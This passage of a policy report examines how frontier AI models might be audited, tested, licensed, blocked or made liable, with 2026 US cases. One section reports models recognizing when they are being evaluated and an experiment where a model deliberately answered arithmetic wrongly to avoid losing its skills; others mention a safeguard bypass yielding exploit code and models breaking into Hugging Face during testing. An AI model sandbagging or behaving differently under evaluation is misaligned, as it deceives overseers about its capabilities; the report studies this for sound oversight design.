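Illinois's yearly outside audit, which starts in 2028, covers a company's compliance and internal controls, not the model itself. It isn't clear who will do the audits. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. California is trying to create one and plans to certify verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

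The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of large developers. Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO, which would judge whether the company's safety plan was good enough and whether the company followed it. The IVO could see unredacted records and question staff, and its work would also cover models the company used only internally.

At least every six months, the IVO would have to send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model.

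None of this guarantees that a model is tested before release. A company that released a model every three months could bring out two between reports. The IVO would have to send an extra report if a new model made its earlier conclusions wrong, but that report might come only after the model was on sale. Sexton's main criticism of the bill is that nobody has to decide before release whether to block a model.

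The system would also start slowly. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until about September to write the licensing rules. If it then licensed the first IVO in December, very large developers would have until December 2028 to hire one.

A harder problem is keeping auditors independent. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, and proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment. Supporters often compare AI auditors with financial ones, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* does, but financial auditors can have conflicts of interest too. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and another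 $27 million for other services. Enron's accounts turned out to be badly misleading, and the company collapsed the following year. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and banned those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. (Schellman sells AI assessments, so it would gain from a requirement to use accredited firms.) The FRONTIER Act would give that job to the Commerce Department, which could license an IVO only after finding it independent of the AI industry. A congressional watchdog would report every year on whether IVOs were in fact independent. The bill is stricter about the yearly compliance auditors, banning them from having a financial interest in the developer and banning developers from making payment depend on the result. It leaves the detailed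 rules for IVOs to the department.

An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That would give it a reason to be strict. But the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct and not just carelessness.

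A law could have developers pay for testing without letting them choose the tester. They could pay a fee to the government, which would then test the model itself or assign a private tester.

### How many testers would the government need?

Suppose five developers each make four major releases a year, and each release takes one team six weeks to test.

5 developers × 4 releases × 6 team-weeks = 120 team-weeks a year

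The job would take 2.3 teams if each worked all 52 weeks of the year. If holidays and training leave 46 working weeks, it would take 2.6, so in practice the government would need three. With ten people on each team, at $400,000 a person including overheads, three teams would cost $12 million a year. That is more than CAISI's whole budget as reported by the Associated Press, but only 12% of the $100 million a year that Sexton and others want for it.

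If each developer makes eight major releases a year instead of four, the work doubles to 240 team-weeks, which requires six teams. Three teams could test only 23 of the 40 releases.

Shorter checks for minor updates would help. If half of the 40 releases needed only two weeks each, the total would fall to 160 team-weeks, and four teams could do the work. But someone would have to decide beforehand which updates were minor, and developers would have a reason to call most of theirs minor.

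Demand for testing is also uneven over the year, because companies often hurry to match a competitor's release. If all five developers submitted a model in the same week, three teams would finish three tests after six weeks and the other two after twelve. Those last two tests would miss an eight-week deadline, even though three teams have enough capacity over a full year.

Khan expects skilled staff to be a bigger constraint than computing power, because running a model costs far less than training one. That is probably right for a body with $100 million, but computing costs vary widely. A successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network cost a median of $168, while METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 of AI computation, according to Stan. If each of the 20 tests in the original example cost that much, the total would be $8 million, most of CAISI's present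 budget. OpenAI paid for METR's computation, which is a conflict of interest even if it did not affect the findings.

### When the tester misses the deadline

OpenAI proposed a deadline for each government evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". The rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and Congress could weaken it further without changing the law by cutting CAISI's budget.

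American drug law had a similar default until 1962. A company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey of the FDA could hold up thalidomide because telling its maker that the application was incomplete restarted the 60 days. OpenAI's proposal gives CAISI no comparable way to extend its review.

Developers have good reasons to want a deadline. Without one, an understaffed agency could delay a safe model for months, and an administration could stall a company it disliked without having to justify a refusal. Khan suggests either funding the tester properly or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. A law could, for example, allow one extra month if the tester explained in writing what work remained. Lawmakers would still need to specify what happens when the extension ends.

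Even if the deadline were met, OpenAI's plan would let the developer release a model that CAISI had found dangerous. Khan thinks publishing the findings and leaving developers liable for severe harm would be enough for most risks, but not for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit can't undo it.

### What a passing grade can miss

A passing result can go out of date, because users may later find ways to make the same model do more. Other dangers appear before release, as the Hugging Face break-in did. The tester therefore needs access during development and the authority to repeat tests after release.

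A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of tests and of real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans.

Besides recognizing tests, some models have cheated on them. In an experiment that Apollo Research published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally answered almost every multiplication question correctly. When it read that a high score would lead its developers to remove its mathematical skills, it got most of the questions wrong. Apollo designed the experiment to see whether this could happen, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary tests. But it means regulators can't always be reassured by a low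 score.

Testers can make their tests look more like normal use, or train the model briefly on the task to see whether its score jumps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A law could require testers to state which level they reached, so that customers don't mistake a quick inspection for proof of safety.

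Even an honest test can make a model seem safer than it is if it covers the wrong things. A model could pass every test for weapons and hacking and still give harmful advice to a suicidal teenager. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the main sources of risk and do more to protect AI companies than the public.

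### Is the science good enough?

Sexton argues that testing should be compulsory because some of the dangerous capabilities, especially in hacking, already exist. Voluntary testing works only while companies cooperate, and CAISI is too small to test models systematically. Without a regular testing process, governments still make decisions about models, but often on worse evidence. In June, for example, Washington restricted Anthropic's Fable after another company reported a way around its safeguards.

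There is evidence that outside testing works. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Tests on AISI's hardest network also showed a clear difference between OpenAI's newest models and an older one. ARI says the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, which is a reason not to leave testing to them.

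Opponents can reply that the science is too immature to decide whether a company may sell its product. Some supporters of outside verification partly agree. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate from Fathom says that researchers are nowhere near the science that serious oversight needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that even the best outside assessments lack features standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. The experts' poor predictions in Hong's trial also showed that indirect evidence can mislead.

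The evidence is much stronger for some risks than others, so a law could treat them differently. It could make a model's release depend partly on a realistic hacking test, but for now require only that the results of tests for loss of control be reported.

Regulators can put more weight on a dangerous test result than on a reassuring one. If a model takes over a realistic copy of a hospital network, the test has shown that it can, and the developer should have to explain why its safeguards will stop a criminal from using it to do the same. If the model fails, the tester may not have found the right prompt. Sexton says that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", but still wants the tests to be compulsory.

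## Requiring a licence, or giving government power to block a model

Failing a safety test makes little difference if the developer can release the model anyway. To prevent this, lawmakers can require developers to get permission in advance or let an official block a model that looks dangerous. They have four designs to choose from.

| Design | Familiar example | When an official decides | Main weakness |
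|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | Building permit | Before training starts | There is no model to test yet |
| Licence to release | Approval of a new drug | After training, before sale | The model may do harm inside the company first |
| Licence for the company | Bank charter | Before the company starts work, with inspections later | No official has to examine each model |
| Power to stop a model | Grounding an airliner | When someone finds a danger | It can't recall open weights that people have downloaded |

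An official deciding whether to license a training run could judge only the developer's plans, such as how it will protect the weights and when it will pause to run tests. Reviewing those plans would still have some value, because a model can do harm before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, before a licence to release would have applied.

Requiring a licence to release a model puts the decision at the point when the evidence is best, because testers can examine the finished model. Licensing the company instead would fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that frontier developers resemble banks. But revoking that licence would shut down the whole business, so a regulator might never dare to do it.

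A power to stop models burdens developers the least, since officials would never examine most models. The EU has had such a power since August 2026. The Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Lawmakers can also combine designs, as American nuclear law did for decades by requiring one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

### How drug approval works, and what transfers to AI

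People who want developers to need a licence before releasing a model often call for "an FDA for AI". Under American drug law, a company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the FDA the results with a plan for human trials and waits 30 days, during which the agency can put the plan on hold. The first trials usually involve 20 to 100 people and are mainly meant to find a safe dose. Later trials test for benefits and side effects, with up to about 3,000 patients in the last stage. The company then applies for approval, and FDA reviewers examine the data, usually aiming to decide within about ten months of accepting the application. An approval covers a particular use, and the FDA can demand further studies or withdraw the approval later.

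In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell consider whether FDA-style approval would suit AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. They think simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly, partly because models keep changing. Their other reasons are that nobody knows the range of possible harms or how likely they are, that harm can spread to people who never used the model, and that several companies may share responsibility for it.

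A drug's risks are also easier to measure than a model's. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of producing at least one case, but no trial can measure the chance that somebody will use a model to start a pandemic. A model, unlike a drug, also faces opponents, because criminals will search for the one prompt in a million that gets past its safeguards.

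Other parts of drug regulation would work fairly well for AI. A regulator could agree the tests with a developer before training ends, see the raw results, and pause development. It could let a few hundred vetted users use a model before it is released to millions, and could require the developer to keep looking for problems after approval.

Licensing and blocking models both depend on having tests that predict harm. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues warned that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing can each fail to solve the intended problem or conflict with another public goal. A licence based on poor tests would do both, because it would delay safe models and officially approve dangerous ones.

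### China's filing system

China already runs an approval system for AI. Under its 2023 rules, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that can influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, the company can't launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing.

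Technical guidance from February 2024 requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse. It must refuse no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, which prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

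The system has not stopped Chinese companies from launching products. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect, and the regulator had accepted 346 services by March 2025. So a government can approve AI services in large numbers without destroying the industry.

But it is much easier to check what a chatbot says about politics than to check whether a model could take over a power grid. The rules also exempt research and internal use, and they don't require approval to publish a model's weights for people abroad.

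### How licensing fell out of favour

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made licensing a mainstream idea in the United States. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. IBM's witness at the same hearing preferred rules for particular uses of AI. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a law that would create a licensing body, but Congress didn't pass such a law.

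Startups and open-source developers suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out. A licensing agency would also have had no agreed test to apply. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden administration order that had made developers share safety test results. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

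Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would have barred developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill did not advance, and the states that passed laws on frontier models relied on disclosure instead.

### The summer of 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the politics of AI regulation. The White House drafted an order on testing new models, but the signing stalled for weeks over how compulsory to make it. According to The Washington Times (2026), an earlier draft would have given the government more than 30 days with each model. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks reportedly opposed that draft, while OpenAI supported the order.

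President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. It tells agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get it early, and to work with the government in picking those partners. Officials could therefore see a model more than 30 days before its public release, although some news reports describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The order also states that nothing in its testing section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

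Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received an export control directive from the Commerce Department.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Many accounts instead describe the directive itself as an order to take the models offline. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

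The government didn't publish the letter or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Commerce most likely relied on a 2018 export control law, which lets it privately tell a company that certain exports need a licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China, but never one this broad. The export law could apply to a foreign engineer in California because letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export".

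A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards triggered the directive. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the finding look minor, but if its account is right, the directive blocked access to a capability people could easily get elsewhere.

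US government staff had also helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but that gave Anthropic no protection three days after the launch. A company with a formal approval would at least have known the grounds on which it could lose that approval.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the new safeguards. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models after 18 days.

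During those same weeks, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26 with around 20 partners, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. It adds that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The broad release followed on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

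The preview looked a little like an early drug trial, except that nobody had published what result would end it.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the administration would not disclose the contents of the finished framework that the June order had called for, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. More than ten companies discussed the framework at the White House on August 4. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that advisers told them it would not cover open-weight models for now. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

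### Did the government create a licence?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides what standard a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent was hardly free.

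In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy's explanation is more about incentives. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Customers also value early access, which gives developers a reason to join the scheme that supplies it. Reddy finds it unlikely, after June, that companies will ignore a scheme nobody can enforce.

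The administration answers that the framework is voluntary and that the June order rules out a licence. A source told Axios that officials stepped in over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, not because they were becoming stricter. In its public dealings with the companies, the White House has also continued to let them regulate themselves. On September 30, six of them signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as the latest step in that approach.

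The administration is right about the order but not about everything the government did. The order's disclaimer covers only the testing section and leaves other laws unchanged. When Commerce lifted the controls, it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). So the government did require a licence for 18 days, though only for foreign nationals' access.

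The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear. No known order compelled OpenAI to wait, and it could have refused. But a request is harder to refuse when it comes from an official who has just restricted a competitor's product.

A proper licensing law would include published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. In June the companies had none of these. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and court review.

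### Proposed powers to block a model

Several bills would replace this improvised approach with a power set out in law. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, about three weeks after the controls on Anthropic ended. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and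 then go to a federal court in Washington. The fine for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. A company earning $10 billion a year from one model takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop it. Wilful violations would also be a crime.

The word "imminent" is a weaker limit than it seems. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, an "imminent" catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A secretary could therefore argue that a small but real chance of disaster is already present, even if nobody expects an attack soon.

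The bill might also have weakened Anthropic's main defence in June, which was that other models could do the same thing. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible from another source, but that source can't be another foundation model. Anthropic's better argument would have been about scale, since a few minor software flaws fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent another improvised order, but Commerce might still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. The bill's limits on state law don't mention blocking, so a state might be able to adopt the shutdown orders that California's governor has recommended. The floor preemption that Trahan proposed in November would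 make that clearer.

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating the Senate's bill, which would let a company go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. When Stan reported on the talks in mid-September, no text had appeared and the negotiators had not decided how much power to give the government.

Anthropic has said since June that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make blocking a release hard. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency or official could suspend a model.

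| Power | Who decides | Time limit | How a company can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls of June 2026 | Commerce Department | None; lifted after 18 days | Very limited court review |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Hearing, then federal court |
| Senate draft | The government; details unsettled | Not public | Federal court |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court | Not reported | By opposing the petition before any block |

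Safety advocates were furious about the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it makes a model much harder to block and lets evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft, but the wording it called imprecise was about preempting state law.

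A company that has lost its main product overnight has good reason to want a judge involved. Going to court first need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day. Proof is the bigger difficulty, since in the first hours after someone finds a dangerous flaw, officials may have one worrying report and no time to check it. The FRONTIER Act would let them act on that report and justify themselves afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require them to convince a judge first. If the model had open weights, a few days' delay could make the order pointless.

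Any of these laws would work better with an agreed measure of how serious a security bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first point, which would have given officials a reason to ask for a fix before cutting anyone off.

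### When a licence is worth its cost

A licence to release prevents some harm, but it also delays every model and blocks some safe ones. It is worth having if:

q × s × H > D + (1 − q) × f × B

Here q is the share of models that would cause a disaster if released, s is the share of those that officials catch, and H is the harm each would do. On the other side, D is the loss from delaying each model, f is the share of safe models that officials wrongly refuse, and B is the value of a safe model.

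Whether a licence does more good than harm depends on how common and how harmful dangerous models are, how often officials catch them, and how much delays and mistaken refusals cost. As an invented example, suppose 1% of models are dangerous, each would do $100 billion of harm, and officials catch half of them. The licence then prevents an average of $500 million of harm per model. Suppose also that delay costs $300 million per model, and that officials refuse 2% of safe models, each worth $5 billion. The refusals cost an average of $99 million per model, which brings the total cost to $399 million, less than the harm prevented.

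| Assumptions | Harm prevented per model | Cost per model | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $500 million | $399 million | Yes |
| Officials catch 30% of dangerous models | $300 million | $399 million | No |
| They catch 30%, but delay costs half as much | $300 million | $249 million | Yes |
| They catch 50%, but half the harm happens anyway through another model | $250 million | $399 million | No |

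With the original costs, officials would have to catch about 40% of dangerous models for the policy to break even. Nobody knows whether current tests could do that. Speeding up reviews is more practical than improving detection, because it depends more on staff and money than on new science.

A power to stop models after release may be better value than a licence. Suppose it catches only 15% of dangerous models in time, but delays nobody and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of safe ones. It would prevent $150 million of harm per model at a cost of about $25 million, a net gain of $125 million compared with $101 million for the licence. But if each disaster would do $1 trillion of harm instead of $100 billion, the licence would have a much larger net gain, about $4.6 billion compared with $1.5 billion. This largely explains why people who expect the worst disasters want approval before release.

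### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and use it to keep competitors out. A licence makes this easier than a disclosure rule. If approval takes six weeks, a startup with one model has to pay its staff during that time without any sales, while a company with several products can keep selling the others.

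The AI companies don't seem to agree on what they want, though. Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed a draft voluntary order that OpenAI was willing to support. 高 describes Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as a separate camp that defends open-weight models and warns that early limits on models would hand the market to a few closed developers. All three are large firms, but startups gave the same warning about Altman's proposal in 2023.

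Exempting small developers, publishing the criteria and setting deadlines would all reduce the danger. Early access to models could also become a less obvious form of favouritism. The partners in the GPT-5.6 preview got the model 13 days before their competitors did. If officials help to choose the partners, companies will lobby to be chosen.

### Political abuse

The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. An administration could also hold back one company's model while letting a friendlier company release its own. Both cases are hypothetical, but there is some basis for suspecting favouritism. In February, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Just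 Security notes that this led some people to wonder whether the June directive was aimed at the company.

The same think tank accepts that the directive may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overturn an order.

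The government used this power in June without a new law, so refusing to pass one won't keep the power from a president. Just Security argues that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may be left with only one-off private directives. But a statute's value depends on how well it limits the power. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, two and a half times as long as the controls on Anthropic. A president who wanted to hurt a company could do a lot of damage in that time, so how soon the company gets a hearing matters more than whether it has a right to one.

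### Is a model a form of speech?

American courts are very suspicious of any rule that makes people get official permission before they publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour, by two votes to one, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. It held that the program's source code was a form of expression, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion with too little court supervision. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the case ended without a final answer.

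The events of June 2026 closely resemble that case, since both involved an export licence for software. But the panel relied on the fact that cryptographers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, and nobody reads a trillion model weights that way. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program did. Courts haven't decided how these cases apply to model weights. A law that blocks a company from selling access to a model on its own servers would be easier to defend than one that stops a researcher from publishing weights.

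Lawmakers can reduce the risk through procedural rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said the censor must act quickly, go to court itself and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft fits these requirements well because the government has to file the case. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government, but the developer has to ask for the hearing.

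### Models released abroad

The June controls show that a national block may achieve little. While Americans had no access to Fable, attackers could have downloaded Kimi K2.7, which, according to Anthropic, could do the same thing.

That is a strong argument against blocking a model for something open models can already do, but a weaker one when a new model can do something no other can. A sensible blocking law would therefore make officials compare a model with the open-weight models already available. This requirement is close to the first test in Anthropic's scoring scheme, but the FRONTIER Act's wording partly discourages such a comparison.

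Blocking by nationality has its own drawbacks. The June directive shut out allied governments, foreign hospitals and Anthropic's foreign staff as well as any spies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find out which of their internal tools call such models and which foreign employees use them. A foreign customer that has done this has good reason to consider an open-weight Chinese model, which nobody can switch off.

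## Making developers pay for harm

Licences and blocking orders work only if an official recognizes a dangerous model in time. Liability doesn't depend on this, because a developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has its own reason to look for dangers. But software companies have rarely had to pay, and courts are now deciding how many of the reasons for that apply to AI.

### Why software makers have seldom paid

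In 1993 a building contractor called Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to calculate its bid for a hospital project. A bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug, but its licence limited damages to the price of the software. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), Washington State's highest court upheld that limit. Most software licences have similar terms, and they usually disclaim any warranty that the program works.

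These terms don't bind a stranger who never accepted them, and American commercial law presumes that a company can't use them against a consumer whom its product has physically injured. A warning can still help the company. When Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented, OpenAI pointed to terms of use that describe the chatbot as "not fully reliable", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). The judge let the case continue at first but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of such warnings.

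Tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence that don't depend on a contract, offers little help to someone who has only lost money. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines had damaged only themselves, and the Supreme Court told the ships' operators to rely on their contracts. Most states have a similar rule, and most software failures cost money without injuring anyone. The rule can also block claims by people who had no contract with the defendant. In 2019 California's highest court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove thousands of residents away. Courts might also reject claims from shops that had to close because an AI agent disabled a payment network.

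A third obstacle is that strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defect even if it was careful, covers only products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. It said that software that fails to do its job might be one, but didn't decide the question.

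Finally, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provides. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them. The court ruled that AOL wasn't liable for leaving them up, even though Zeran had complained. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the answers, but whether it protects those answers is unsettled. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI.

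### When the threat of paying works

In January 1944 a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that a person is careless for leaving out a precaution if:

B < P × L

B is the cost (or "burden") of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. If the precaution makes the accident less likely but doesn't rule it out, P is the reduction in its probability.

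Suppose an AI coding assistant deletes the data of 1,000 customers a year, at a cost of $20,000 each. A safeguard costing $5 million a year would prevent 80% of these losses, or $16 million. A company that has to compensate every victim will buy it. If only a quarter of the victims can prove what happened, the safeguard saves the company just $4 million, so the company is better off letting the deletions continue.

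Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year. But a company with $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so the precaution would reduce its expected loss by only $25 million a year.

| | Deleted data, all victims paid | Deleted data, a quarter paid | Catastrophe |
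|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $5 million | $5 million | $200 million |
| Average harm prevented | $16 million | $16 million | $500 million |
| Average damages the company avoids | $16 million | $4 million | $25 million |
| Does the precaution pass Hand's test? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it save the company money? | Yes | No | No |

The precaution would be worth buying only if the company had at least $400 billion to lose. Some AI developers have very high valuations, but much of that value is expected future profit, which would disappear after a catastrophe.

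The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. It has already happened with nuclear power. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima plant liable without limit for the 2011 disaster, but had required it to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover for the site. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, and the company survived only because the government financed it and took control.

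Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making developers pay for possible disasters in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an AI agent does $1 million of damage in an incident with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. A court would add about $100 million for the disaster that didn't happen. This would suit an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which did limited damage but posed a larger danger. However, someone would have to estimate the odds. The Supreme Court has also said, in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be a hundred times as large.

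### Insurance and the nuclear model

Another remedy is to make developers buy insurance, as LawAI proposes. A victim could then collect even if the developer went bankrupt. The insurer might also inspect the developer, charge it more for being careless, or refuse to cover it.

Insurers set prices from past claims, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. Some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would amount to a ban if nobody would sell it to them.

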